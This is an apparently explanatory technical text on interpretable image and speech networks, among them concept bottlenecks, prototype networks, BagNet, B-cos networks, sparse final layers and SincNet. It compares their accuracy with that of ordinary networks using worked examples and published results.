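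Koh and colleagues derived a formula for a simple case. Suppose that the concepts are noisy weighted sums of d inputs, and the target is a noisy weighted sum of k concepts. Let σ_C² and σ_Y² be the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the target. With many training examples, the estimation error of the independent bottleneck, divided by that of the ordinary model, is at most

( (k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C² ) / ( σ_Y² + σ_C² ).

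With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the formula gives 0.11 / 1.1, or one tenth. If the concepts are as noisy as the target, it gives about one half. The formula assumes that the concepts contain everything in the inputs that matters for the target, so it leaves out any error caused by a poor list of concepts.

A bottleneck can also make a network rely less on the background. Koh and colleagues cut out the birds and pasted each species onto its own kind of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, and the bottleneck models got between 48% and 50% wrong. Several species share each attribute, so each attribute appears against several backgrounds in training, and no single background predicts it well. On ordinary test photographs, where the background can be a useful clue, a bottleneck may lower accuracy.

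### Correcting the attributes by hand

If a bottleneck model predicts a bone spur where there is none, a doctor can change that entry, and the model will then recompute the grade. An ordinary network has no such entry to correct. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections by replacing predicted attributes with the correct ones from the data set. Correcting two of the ten knee features reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, a large improvement required correcting several groups of attributes, such as all the wing colours.

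These results are too optimistic for birds. Koh and colleagues had replaced each photograph's attribute labels with a majority vote for its species. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every photograph of a crow got it. A simulated correction therefore supplies what is typical of the correct species, which a person looking at an unfamiliar bird may not know.

Corrections helped independently trained models most, because f had learned from correct attributes. In the knee task, when Koh and colleagues made λ too small in joint training, corrections slightly *increased* the error, because the middle layer no longer matched the attributes closely enough for true values to help. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) likewise warns that results depend heavily on λ. Readers can infer little about a joint model's interpretability from its accuracy unless they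 also know how well the attributes work.

### Why an incomplete list limits accuracy

Suppose four species are equally common, and the list of attributes includes only wing colour and beak shape. If two of the species share both, a model that identifies both attributes perfectly still has to guess between those two species. It gets half of those birds right and all the others, so its accuracy can't exceed 75%. More training data won't help, because the remaining 25% is approximation error.

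With n yes-no attributes, at most 2ⁿ descriptions are possible, so separating 200 species takes at least eight attributes. The birds have 112, far more than this minimum, but the model also has to identify them correctly. With independent training, it got 3.4% of the attributes wrong, or nearly four per photograph. These mistakes can make one species look like another even if their correct descriptions differ.

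Researchers have since replaced handmade lists with much longer ones. In many newer models, a language model generates phrases that describe each class, and a second model scores how well each phrase fits the image. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (Jiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes one model with 10,000 phrases for the 200 birds and another with only 32 that is still competitive. Accuracy generally rises with the number of phrases, but a person can't check 10,000 of them for one bird.

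Some recent results suggest that a short list of concepts can be enough. *AnyBottle* (2026) adds concepts where accuracy requires them. On six data sets, it reports matching the accuracy of the opaque network it learned from, with far fewer concepts than earlier methods. On three of these data sets, 27 concepts or fewer gave 90% of its final accuracy. One of the three, Imagenette, has only ten classes, which are easy to tell apart, so it is a much easier test than distinguishing 200 species of bird.

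### Letting other information through

Another solution is to add a side channel that bypasses the list, sending extra numbers from the image directly to the part of the network that chooses the class. It is similar to the residual in the theory of Barbiero and colleagues. Koh and colleagues suggested a side channel for incomplete lists, but warned that it makes the effect of changing an attribute by hand less clear, because the side channel may contain the same attribute.

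Concept embeddings are a less obvious side channel. The network computes two lists of numbers for each attribute, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the attribute's probability. If c is the probability of black wings, the result is

z = c × z_present + (1 − c) × z_absent.

With c = 0.8, the mixture is 80% "present" and 20% "absent". But the network computes both lists from the photograph, so they can also describe the shape of the tail or anything else that helps identify the species, even though the label is still "black wings".

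Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured how much such models rely on the extra information. They ran each model normally, then again with the side channel replaced by something that didn't depend on the image, and scored it by the share of predictions that stayed the same.

Several designs were tested on photographs of celebrities, with attributes such as blond hair, and on a task of adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the digit task, where the concepts (the two digits) are enough to give the answer. These models used the side channel because nothing in training discouraged it.

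Debot and Marra then added a penalty for predictions that changed when the side channel was off. On the digits, models with a flexible final step kept high accuracy while hardly using the side channel. On the faces, where the attributes are incomplete, more reliance on attributes generally meant lower accuracy, but the first increases in reliance could reduce it only slightly. In one model that judged whether a person was young, accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.75% while weight shifted from unnamed numbers to attributes such as grey hair.

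A readable final step can make a side channel necessary. Suppose a species has either a black crown or black wings, but never both. A weighted sum of the two attributes can't express this rule, since each attribute must raise the score when it appears alone and lower it when the other is present. A small neural network can learn the rule but is harder to read. A model that keeps the weighted sum has to put the combination in the side channel. On the digits, Debot and Marra found that models with a linear final step were either accurate because of the side channel, or readable and inaccurate.

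Extra information doesn't always make up for a missing attribute either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) used images of robots in a task where the list left out one relevant attribute, foot shape. A concept embedding model encoded foot shape but made little use of it. Even with perfect corrections to the listed attributes, none of the three designs with extra information was more accurate than an ordinary network.

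### Accurate "concepts" that mean nothing

A unit named for one attribute can carry other information too. Suppose a model gives "black wings" a score of 0.91 for most crows and 0.95 for most ravens. Both scores mean "yes", but the final step can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this information leakage. It may explain part of the advantage of joint training over independent training on birds, because independent training trains the final step on plain yes-or-no values.

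Random words provide a stronger demonstration. Many recent bottlenecks use CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into lists of numbers of the same length. To score a word against an image, the model multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the products. Suppose the lists have only two numbers, with (3, 1) for an image, (1, 1) for the word "pizza" and (1, −1) for "ladder". The scores are 3 + 1 = 4 for "pizza" and 3 − 1 = 2 for "ladder". Half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 1, so the two scores are enough to recover the image's whole list, even though the image shows neither a pizza nor a ladder.

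The same holds for longer lists. If the image's list has d numbers, d words that point in independent directions are enough to recover it, and a final layer of weights can then do anything it could have done with the original list. This resembles the rotation experiment in *Network Dissection*, in which scrambled filters kept all the information but lost their meaning. Jiang and colleagues report that, according to earlier studies, a large enough set of random words is about as accurate as a set of sensible ones. CLIP's lists typically have 512 or 768 numbers, so a bottleneck with 10,000 phrases has far more than the number needed to recover the list.

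*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found the same result using random mixtures of a network's features as concepts, instead of words. As the number of mixtures grew, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Learned concepts gave only slightly higher accuracy than the same number of random ones. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a bottleneck's concepts are meaningful.

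Labels can also leak the answer because some methods have an automatic labeller check for a concept only in training images of the class that the concept belongs to. A positive label then reveals the class, whatever the concept is called. When *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced the concept names with nonsense such as "bird pizza", the model could still classify some images correctly from one or two of these concepts.

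Designers have responded by changing both the labels and the structure. The nonsense-name study also tested a version in which the labeller considers every concept for every image, so that a label no longer depends on knowing the class. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) splits the decision into a series of smaller ones, each with its own concepts, to limit how much random concepts can contribute. With random concepts, this design scored 75% on CIFAR-10, which is lower than a flat list of the same size but still far above the 10% expected from guessing. The structure therefore reduces leakage but does not stop it.

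The random-word result casts less doubt on the original bottleneck models, because Koh and colleagues compared the models' predicted attributes with human labels and found few errors. This check is weaker for birds because all crows share the same attribute labels. A network could recognise a crow from its beak, report black wings that the photograph doesn't show, and still be marked correct. The knee labels describe individual X-rays, so they are a better test of whether the network detects the features themselves.

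### Whether people see the same similarity

Prototype networks don't use named attributes, so they can't mislabel them, but their comparisons can still mislead people. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its final layer is simple, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two but not the third.

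ProtoPNet's training rewards similarity between lists of numbers, and two image patches can have similar lists without looking alike to a person. *PIP-Net* (2023) calls this a "semantic gap" and gives the example of a single prototype that stands for both a dog and the sun. The highlighted patch can also mislead, because part of what made two "heads" similar may lie outside it. Each cell of the 7-by-7 grid corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, but its numbers depend on a larger area because every convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions.

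CUB's marked body parts make it possible to measure how consistently a prototype matches the same part across photographs of its species. Carretero and colleagues list scores for this consistency. The original ProtoPNet scored 28.3 out of 100 and had 79.2% accuracy on cropped birds, PIP-Net scored 49.8 with 84.3% accuracy, OPAL 50.5 with 85.6%, and LucidPPN, another recent design, 71.2 with 81.5%. These four results don't suggest that greater consistency requires lower accuracy, but the models differ in many other ways, including the underlying network. LucidPPN also uses a separate model to find the parts.

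Chen and colleagues reported that the patches closest to a prototype generally show the same thing, and that most of the exceptions match background and can be removed. The low consistency score suggests that this was too optimistic. Later designers have tried to fix the problem. PIP-Net is trained with the aim of making its similarity agree with human vision, and its weights can't be negative, so finding a relevant part can only add to a species' score. Another variant shows several matching patches for each prototype instead of one, which makes it easier to see what they have in common.

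A consistent prototype may still not help people judge whether a prediction is right. A 2022 study called HIVE tested this by showing nearly 1,000 people explanations from several methods, including ProtoPNet. The explanations made people more inclined to trust the predictions, even the wrong ones, and were not distinct enough for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Willard and colleagues cite other studies in which people found prototype models understandable and easier to troubleshoot than opaque networks. Both findings may be correct, since a developer who looks through many prototypes can notice that several match the background, while someone who sees one plausible pair of wings learns little about whether the prediction is right.

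## Interpretable networks on ImageNet: small patches and aligned weights

Most of the bird classifiers started from pretrained weights and were then trained on only about 6,000 photographs. Interpretable designs can do well under these conditions but worse on ImageNet. OPAL, for example, beat ordinary networks by an average of 2.9 points across the five small datasets that Carretero and colleagues tested, but did not beat them on ImageNet.

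ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs, or about 1,280 for each of its 1,000 classes, compared with 30 per species of bird. With so much data, an ordinary network has less estimation error for a constraint to remove, so the constraint's approximation error matters more. The classes include both fish and typewriters, so a designer can't rely on one list of body parts. A network that starts from random weights must also learn its filters under the constraint, whereas the bird classifiers started with filters from ordinary training. The 50,000 test images are enough to detect small drops in accuracy, since a measured accuracy of 76% has a standard error of about 0.2 points.

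### Scoring each patch on its own

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 that scores small patches of a photograph separately and then averages the scores. BagNet replaces most of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which combine the feature maps at a single position without drawing in neighbouring positions. Each output therefore depends only on a square patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in a photograph 224 pixels wide.

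For each patch, the network computes 2,048 features, and a linear classifier turns them into a score for every class. Suppose a photograph has only three patches and there are two classes:

| Patch | Flamingo | Stork |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 6 | 6 |
| Pink feathers | 5 | −1 |
| Water | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 2 |

The network classifies the image as a flamingo. The beak adds 6/3 = 2 points to both classes, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The feathers add 5/3 to the flamingo's score and subtract 1/3 from the stork's, which accounts for the whole two-point lead. These contributions are exact because the effect of one patch never depends on what is in the others. In an ordinary network, pink feathers might add more to the score when there is a beak above them, and then there is no single correct way to divide the score between the two.

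Because of the same property, BagNet ignores how the patches are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's five highest scores. With 17-pixel patches, BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, it reached 87.6%, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16 and at most 75% for older, hand-designed methods that also ignored the arrangement of patches. The closest baseline, the standard ResNet-50, scores about 93%, so BagNet's design lowers accuracy by about five points with the larger patches.

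The gap partly reflects the value of combining evidence over distances of more than 33 pixels, such as checking that a wheel is attached to a frame. Some of it may also come from BagNet being a smaller network than ResNet-50, since its 1-by-1 filters have a ninth as many weights as the 3-by-3 filters they replace.

Brendel and Bethge also investigated why the loss wasn't larger. They ran VGG-16 on images that kept a photograph's local textures but scrambled its layout. People find many of these images hard to recognise, but VGG-16 still scored 79.4%. They also covered several separate parts of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together. In VGG-16, covering parts more than 30 pixels apart had nearly independent effects, as it does in BagNet. VGG-16 had therefore learned to classify images in a similar way to BagNet without having its constraint. Deeper and more accurate networks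 relied more on interactions between distant parts, which fits the larger gap between BagNet and ResNet-50.

The patch scores also showed when BagNet relied on the wrong evidence, which accuracy doesn't measure. It often recognised a tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it, and it mistook a photograph of a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because of some green cucumber in the picture. Brendel and Bethge also simplified the explanations by replacing each patch score with 0 or 1, depending on whether it passed a threshold, which would let a person follow a decision by counting patches. At the best thresholds, this lowered top-5 accuracy by only 3 to 4 points.

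How the network scores a patch is still opaque. A 33 × 33 pixel patch contains 3,267 colour values, which pass through dozens of layers before the network produces a score. A viewer can see that the fingers counted as evidence for a tench and guess why, but can't read the reason from the network.

### Making weights match the image

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, took a different approach that lets a network use the whole photograph. They changed the calculation that every filter performs. Write the part of the input under a filter as a list of numbers, x, and the filter's weights as a list, w. An ordinary filter computes

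‖w‖ × ‖x‖ × cos(x, w),

where ‖x‖ is the length of x (the square root of the sum of its squared values) and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A B-cos filter computes

‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|^B × sign(cos(x, w)).

The designer chooses B, usually 2. For example, the input (3, 4) has length 5. The weights (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. The weights (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6 with the input, so an ordinary filter gives 5 × 0.6 = 3, while a B-cos filter with B = 2 gives 5 × 0.6² = 1.8.

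Training can increase an ordinary filter's output by making its weights larger. This doesn't work for a B-cos filter, because its output doesn't depend on the length of w. The output can't exceed ‖x‖, and it reaches that limit only if the weights point in the same direction as the input. Likewise, the whole network's score can reach its maximum only if the filters in every layer align with their inputs. Since training rewards high scores for the correct class, it pushes the weights towards patterns common in photographs of that class.

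### Reducing the network to one set of weights

A B-cos filter's output can also be written as an ordinary weighted sum, with the weights scaled to length 1, multiplied by |cos(x, w)|^(B−1). For a given photograph, each filter's multiplier is a fixed number, so each layer multiplies its input by a fixed table of weights. Multiplying these tables together gives a single table, W(x), and the network's scores are exactly W(x) times the photograph.

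Suppose a photograph has two pixels, with values 3 and 4. The first layer has two filters, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and B is 2. Their cosines with the input are 0.6 and 0.8, so their outputs are 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The second layer has one filter, with weights (0.6, 0.8). Its cosine with (1.8, 3.2) is 0.991, and its output is 0.991 × (0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 3.2) = 3.61. Collecting the multipliers for each pixel gives

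0.357 × 3 + 0.634 × 4 = 1.07 + 2.54 = 3.61.

The first pixel contributed 1.07 to the score and the second 2.54. A real network has many more pixels and layers, but the calculation is the same.

Ordinary CNNs also reduce to a weighted sum of pixels for each photograph, but the weights usually look like noise. Most add biases, constants that don't come from any pixel, so the pixel contributions don't add up to the score. Böhle and colleagues remove the biases. In later tests with biases left in, the biases made up most of the difference in score between the top two classes in some networks.

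The contributions are exact, but they don't predict how the output would change if a pixel changed. The earlier single filter with weights (0.6, 0.8) gives an output of 5 for the input (3, 4), and the first pixel contributes 1.8. Setting that pixel to 0 lowers the output to 2.56, a drop of 2.44 rather than 1.8, because the changed input also matches the weights less well. BagNet doesn't have this problem when the changes are more than a patch width away.

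To check whether the contributions point to the right part of an image, the researchers arranged nine photographs of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the positive contributions to a class fell inside that class's photograph. Spreading the contributions evenly would give 11%. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports 24.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 90.4% for a B-cos version. This test measures only location, so a person can see that the contributions fall on a dog without learning why they support "husky" over "malamute".

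An exact explanation can also be unhelpful. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) found in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* that some networks used the edges of the photograph to raise the scores of all classes, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong ones. The explanations correctly highlighted the edges but showed little about the object. The researchers changed the training targets to encourage positive evidence from the object.

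### What alignment costs

The 2022 version had to do without batch normalisation. Its accuracy ranged from 0.6 points above the ordinary network, for VGG-11, to 1.9 points below it, for Inception. Calculating the cosines also increased computing time by up to 60%. The 2023 version restored a modified form of normalisation and covered more networks. These are some of its results, now for top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-scoring class:

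| Network | Training | Ordinary | B-cos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 69.8% | 68.7% | −1.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.1% | 75.9% | −0.2 |
| ResNet-152 | Standard | 78.3% | 76.6% | −1.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | Standard | 74.4% | 73.6% | −0.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | Standard | 77.1% | 76.6% | −0.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Long | 80.9% | 79.5% | −1.4 |
| ResNet-152 | Long | 82.3% | 80.2% | −2.1 |
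| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Long | 82.5% | 77.5% | −5.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Long | 84.1% | 79.7% | −4.4 |

With standard training, all eleven CNNs tested were less accurate in the B-cos version, by an average of 1.1 points. Chance could explain the smallest differences, but probably not a drop in all eleven.

Böhle and colleagues note that the difference disappears if the ordinary networks also have no biases. In that comparison, the B-cos ResNet-50 was 2.4 points ahead and the B-cos ResNet-101 was 6.2 points ahead. This helps separate the effect of alignment from the effect of removing biases. But the ordinary ResNet-101 lost about seven points without its biases, which made it much weaker than the networks people normally use. Böhle and colleagues removed the biases to make the explanations complete, so any accuracy lost by removing them is part of the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

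They attribute the larger accuracy losses for ConvNeXt to a training procedure that its designers had tuned carefully for the ordinary version. This is plausible, because nobody had tuned a B-cos ConvNeXt as carefully, but it remains untested.

Changing B within one design gives a cleaner test of the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, Böhle and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at 93.8% with B = 1.25, then fell to 93.2% at B = 2 and 92.4% at B = 2.5. The explanations became better at locating objects as B, and with it the degree of alignment, increased.

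### Converting an ordinary network

To reuse the work that has gone into ordinary networks, Arya and colleagues convert a trained one into a B-cos network instead of training from scratch. They first rewrite it as a B-cos network with B = 1, which gives exactly the same outputs. They then set B to 2, remove the biases, and train for another 90 epochs so that the weights can adjust.

The converted networks were often more accurate than the originals, but they had also trained for longer. Arya and colleagues therefore gave the ordinary networks the same extra training:

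| Network | Original | Ordinary, extra training | Converted, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, stronger original | 80.9% | 77.7% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

This is the fairest comparison for B-cos networks, because both versions start from the same weights and go through the same procedure. They differ by half a point or less, and each version is ahead in some cases.

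The third row shows the limits of that result. Converting the stronger ResNet-50 in this way lowered its accuracy from 80.9% to 77.3%. The extra training alone accounted for 3.2 points of that loss, and the conversion added only 0.4. A gentler procedure might preserve more of the original accuracy, but it might also reveal a larger difference between the converted and unconverted networks.

Arya and colleagues also tried several values of B for the weaker ResNet-50. Accuracy was 76.5% at B = 1, 76.8% at B = 1.25 and 76.6% at B = 2. The score on the grid test rose from 45.8% at B = 1 to 92.4% at B = 2. These are single runs, but they show no sign that locating the evidence more precisely made this network less accurate.

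A converted network can match the original's accuracy on ImageNet but be less accurate on other images. Arya and colleagues converted CLIP, a pair of networks that matches images with text, by training its image network to reproduce the original's outputs on ImageNet photographs. Without further training for particular classes, the converted CLIP scored 59% on ImageNet, compared with 60% for the original. It scored 37% instead of 54% on a collection of car models, and 38% instead of 58% on handwritten digits. The conversion used far fewer images than CLIP's original training, which may explain the lower scores better than the B-cos filters do.

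### Using only a few features per class

A B-cos network gives the contribution of each pixel, but its last layer may still combine thousands of features. The final layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights for each class, or about two million in total. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the rest of the network unchanged and refitted this layer with a penalty on its weights, β:

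λ × [ (1 − α)/2 × Σβ² + α × Σ|β| ].

The |β| term sets many weights to exactly zero. Shrinking a small weight barely reduces its square but reduces its absolute value by the full amount, so a feature that hardly helps gets a weight of zero. Raising λ removes more features. By fitting the layer for a series of values of λ, Wong and colleagues could choose how much accuracy to give up in order to use fewer features.

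They found accurate layers that used only 20 to 30 features per class. The layer they chose for further study was 72.2% accurate, compared with 74.0% for the ordinary one. Keeping only the ten highest-weighted features for each class reduced the chosen layer's accuracy to 69.8% and the ordinary layer's to 58.5%, so a list of the ordinary layer's ten most important features would leave out much of what it uses.

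Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, went down to an average of five features per class. They also limited the number of different features in the whole layer, so that a person could examine every one. Unlike Wong and colleagues, they then retrained the rest of the network to suit the new layer. These are their averages over four runs with a ResNet-50:

| Features per class | Features in the whole layer | Before retraining | After retraining |
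|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 76.1% | not tested |
| 5 | up to 2,048 | 62.2% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 50 | 44.8% | 72.8% |

If the features are not retrained, accuracy falls slowly as the number of features per class drops to a few dozen, and steeply below that. Retraining them removes almost all of the loss at five features per class. This probably doesn't explain why the sparse network ended up ahead of the ordinary one, whose accuracy might also have risen with more training. Arya and colleagues' extra training raised an ordinary ResNet-50 from the same 76.1% to 76.8%.

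Limiting the network to 50 features reduces accuracy more clearly, by 3.3 points compared with the ordinary network. With 2,048 features and five per class, each feature serves only two or three classes on average, so it can become a detector for a single class. Saying that an image shows a husky because the husky feature is active explains very little. With only 50 features, each one serves about 100 classes and has to detect something they share. There are more than two million ways to choose five features from 50, which is more than enough for 1,000 classes, but it is hard to find 50 features that the network can detect reliably and that also separate all the classes.

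A short list of features helps only if people can understand them. Wong and colleagues tested this by showing people pictures of five features that a network used for an unnamed class, then asking which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. People were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

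For this test, Wong and colleagues used a ResNet-50 that had also trained on images altered to mislead it, because pictures of such a network's features are easier to understand. This training had already reduced its accuracy to 61.2%, and with the sparse layer used in the test, which had about 39 features per class, it scored 57.7%. The result is good evidence that a sparse layer makes a network easier for people to predict, but it doesn't show that they could predict the more accurate network, which scored 72.2%, equally well.

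### The present gap

More recent designs lose less accuracy when using few features. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) builds on *QPM* and its all-or-nothing features, using five per class from a set of 50. The method makes many pairs of similar classes share all their features except one. In a version with three features per class, for example, shiny and bronzed cowbirds differ only in a feature that detects a red eye. Forcing too many classes into such pairs can reduce accuracy, because some aren't similar enough.

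Norrenbrock and colleagues report that CHiQPM keeps 99% of the accuracy of uninterpretable models and more than halves the gap on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 at 76.1% would lose about 0.8 points if it kept 99% of its accuracy. Their later MonoQPM splits mixed features, which left top-1 accuracy unchanged on birds and cars.

This, together with OPAL's loss of 0.6 points and the 1.4 points that a B-cos ResNet-50 lost with long training, suggests that interpretable networks now score roughly half a point to two points below their ordinary counterparts. The main exception is ConvNeXt, which loses four to five points. The gap is also larger when the comparison is with any ordinary CNN rather than the direct counterpart. The best B-cos CNN in the 2023 study scored 80.2%, almost four points below the ordinary ConvNeXt-Base. Unlike wavelet networks, none of these designs builds knowledge of images into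 its filters.

Each of these methods loses accuracy but provides only part of an explanation. A B-cos network traces a score back to pixels but may combine thousands of features to compute it, while a sparse final layer uses a handful of features that come from an opaque network. In 2023, Norrenbrock and colleagues suggested putting a sparse layer on top of a B-cos network. If the losses added up, a ResNet-50 would lose 3.3 points from being limited to 50 features and another 1.4 from alignment. The combined loss could be smaller if features that already match visible patterns are easier to share between classes.

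## Band-pass filters in speech networks

The ImageNet designs in the previous section constrain how a network combines evidence but use no knowledge of what photographs contain. Speech engineers can build domain knowledge into the filters. A voice is a mixture of vibrations at different frequencies, and speech software has traditionally started by measuring the energy in each of a few dozen frequency bands. These bands usually follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing by making them narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. The software then takes the logarithm of each band's energy and passes the results to a classifier.

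Fixed bands may blur details that a particular task needs, such as the exact pitch of a voice. Some researchers therefore train CNNs on the waveform itself, which typically consists of 16,000 measurements per second. A first-layer filter is then a short list of weights that slides along the recording, as the toy filter slid over an image. Its frequency response shows how strongly it reacts to a pure tone at each frequency. A band-pass filter reacts to one range of frequencies and suppresses the rest.

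Ordinary training can set every weight of a filter freely, so the filter doesn't have to be band-pass. In *Interpretable Convolutional Filters with SincNet*, Ravanelli and Bengio (2018) show some filters trained this way that have ragged frequency responses and others that pass several separate bands. They say such shapes are especially common when training data are scarce. Their network, SincNet, allows only band-pass filters in its first layer.

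### Building a filter from two cut-offs

A low-pass filter lets through every frequency up to a cut-off and blocks everything above it. Subtracting a low-pass filter with cut-off f₁ from one with a higher cut-off f₂ leaves only the band between them:

G(f) = rect(f / 2f₂) − rect(f / 2f₁).

Here rect is 1 when its input lies between −½ and ½, and 0 otherwise.

To apply the filter to a waveform, the network needs a list of weights rather than a frequency response. The inverse Fourier transform provides them by adding up a cosine wave for every frequency that passes. For a low-pass filter with cut-off f, the weight n samples from the centre is

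∫ cos(2πνn) dν, from ν = −f to f, = sin(2πfn) / (πn) = 2f sinc(2πfn),

where sinc(x) means sin(x)/x. The band-pass filter is the difference between two of these:

g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n).

Frequencies in the formula are fractions of the sampling rate. At 16,000 samples per second, a band from 1,000 to 2,000 Hz has f₁ = 0.0625 and f₂ = 0.125. The central weight is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125, the weight four samples away is 0 − 0.080 = −0.080, and the weight eight samples away is 0. Training adjusts only the two cut-offs, which determine all the weights through the formula.

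A perfect band-pass filter would need infinitely many weights. Limiting their number causes ripples inside the band and lets through some sound from outside it. Ravanelli and Bengio reduce both effects with a Hamming window, which leaves the central weight unchanged and gradually shrinks the others toward the ends, where they keep 8% of their value. They don't learn a separate volume for each filter, because later layers can weight each filter's output more or less heavily.

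In the experiments, SincNet's first layer had 80 filters of 251 samples each. An ordinary convolutional layer of that size has 20,080 parameters, and SincNet's has 160. The network also has two ordinary convolutional layers and three fully connected layers of 2,048 units, with more than eight million weights between the fully connected layers alone. SincNet therefore removes less than 0.3% of the network's parameters, and this reduction is unlikely to be the main reason for any gain in accuracy.

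### Recognising speakers and speech

The first experiments, in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet* (Ravanelli and Bengio, 2018), tested whether the network could tell who was speaking. Each speaker provided only 12 to 15 seconds of training speech, and the LibriSpeech test sentences lasted two to six seconds. The network classified 200-millisecond pieces of a sentence and averaged the results. The main baseline was the same network with free filters. Two other baselines used hand-made features that are standard summaries of the spectrum, mel filter-bank energies in one and MFCCs in the other.

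| Input | Identification error, TIMIT (462 speakers) | Identification error, LibriSpeech (2,484 speakers) | Verification error, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 0.99% | 2.02% | 0.88% |
| Mel filter bank | 0.86% | 1.55% | 0.60% |
| Waveform, free filters | 1.65% | 1.00% | 0.58% |
| Waveform, SincNet | 0.85% | 0.96% | 0.51% |

Verification means deciding whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine speakers. These figures come from comparing the outputs of the network's last hidden layer for two recordings. A second method uses the network's score for the claimed speaker, and with it SincNet's error was 0.32% and the free network's was 0.36%.

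On TIMIT, SincNet made about half as many mistakes as the free network. But the counts are small, about 12 against 23, because the test had only 1,386 sentences, three per speaker. The paper also gives just one figure per network, without the spread over repeated runs. SincNet's advantage is more convincing because it also got fewer individual pieces of speech wrong, 33.0% against 37.7%.

The gap in identification error shrank from 0.80 points on TIMIT to 0.04 on LibriSpeech. LibriSpeech had more than five times as many speakers and roughly nine hours of training speech, compared with less than two for TIMIT. If a constraint mainly reduces estimation error, the gap should shrink as training data grows. SincNet still trained faster on LibriSpeech, taking 1,200 passes through the data instead of 1,800.

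The hand-made filter bank fits the same explanation. On TIMIT its error was 0.86%, indistinguishable from SincNet's, so learning the cut-offs gave no measurable benefit over bands engineers chose in advance. On LibriSpeech the filter bank was clearly worse than either waveform network. Fixed bands may have too much approximation error for this task, while SincNet can adjust its bands. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the filter-bank network had 40 bands instead of 80 and a different design.

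Part of SincNet's gain over the free network may also come from its initialization rather than from the constraint. Ravanelli and Bengio set its initial cut-offs to the mel bands, but they don't describe a similar start for the free filters. Training a free network whose filters start as the same mel bands would separate the two effects.

The evidence from speech recognition is stronger, because each network had five training runs. *Speech and Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet* (Ravanelli and Bengio, 2018) reports the averages:

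| Input | Phone errors, TIMIT | Word errors, DIRHA |
|---|---|---|
| Mel filter bank | 18.3% | 40.1% |
| Waveform, free filters | 18.1% | 40.1% |
| Waveform, SincNet | 17.2% | 37.2% |

A phone is a single speech sound, and DIRHA consists of sentences recorded in a home with background noise and echoes. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.2 points, so random starting weights can't explain SincNet's advantage. SincNet also beat the hand-made features in these experiments.

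### What the cut-offs reveal

To learn about the task, Ravanelli and Bengio added up the responses of all 80 filters in the speaker-identification network and looked at which frequencies the filters covered most. Reading off each filter's band would only have restated the design.

They found three peaks. The first is in the range of pitch, which averages 133 Hz for men and 234 Hz for women. The second, near 500 Hz, matches the average first formant of English vowels. Formants are frequencies that the throat and mouth amplify, and differ between vowels and between speakers. The third peak, between 900 and 1,400 Hz, covers some second formants, such as that of the vowel "a" at about 1,100 Hz. The free network's filters also emphasised low frequencies but had no clear peaks at the formants.

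In another experiment, Ravanelli and Bengio added noise to TIMIT between 2,000 and 2,500 Hz. After one hour of speech, SincNet's filters already showed a visible gap in that band, while the free network's did not. By the end of training, both networks had learned to avoid the band. An engineer could use a plot of the filters to notice that part of a microphone's range is useless.

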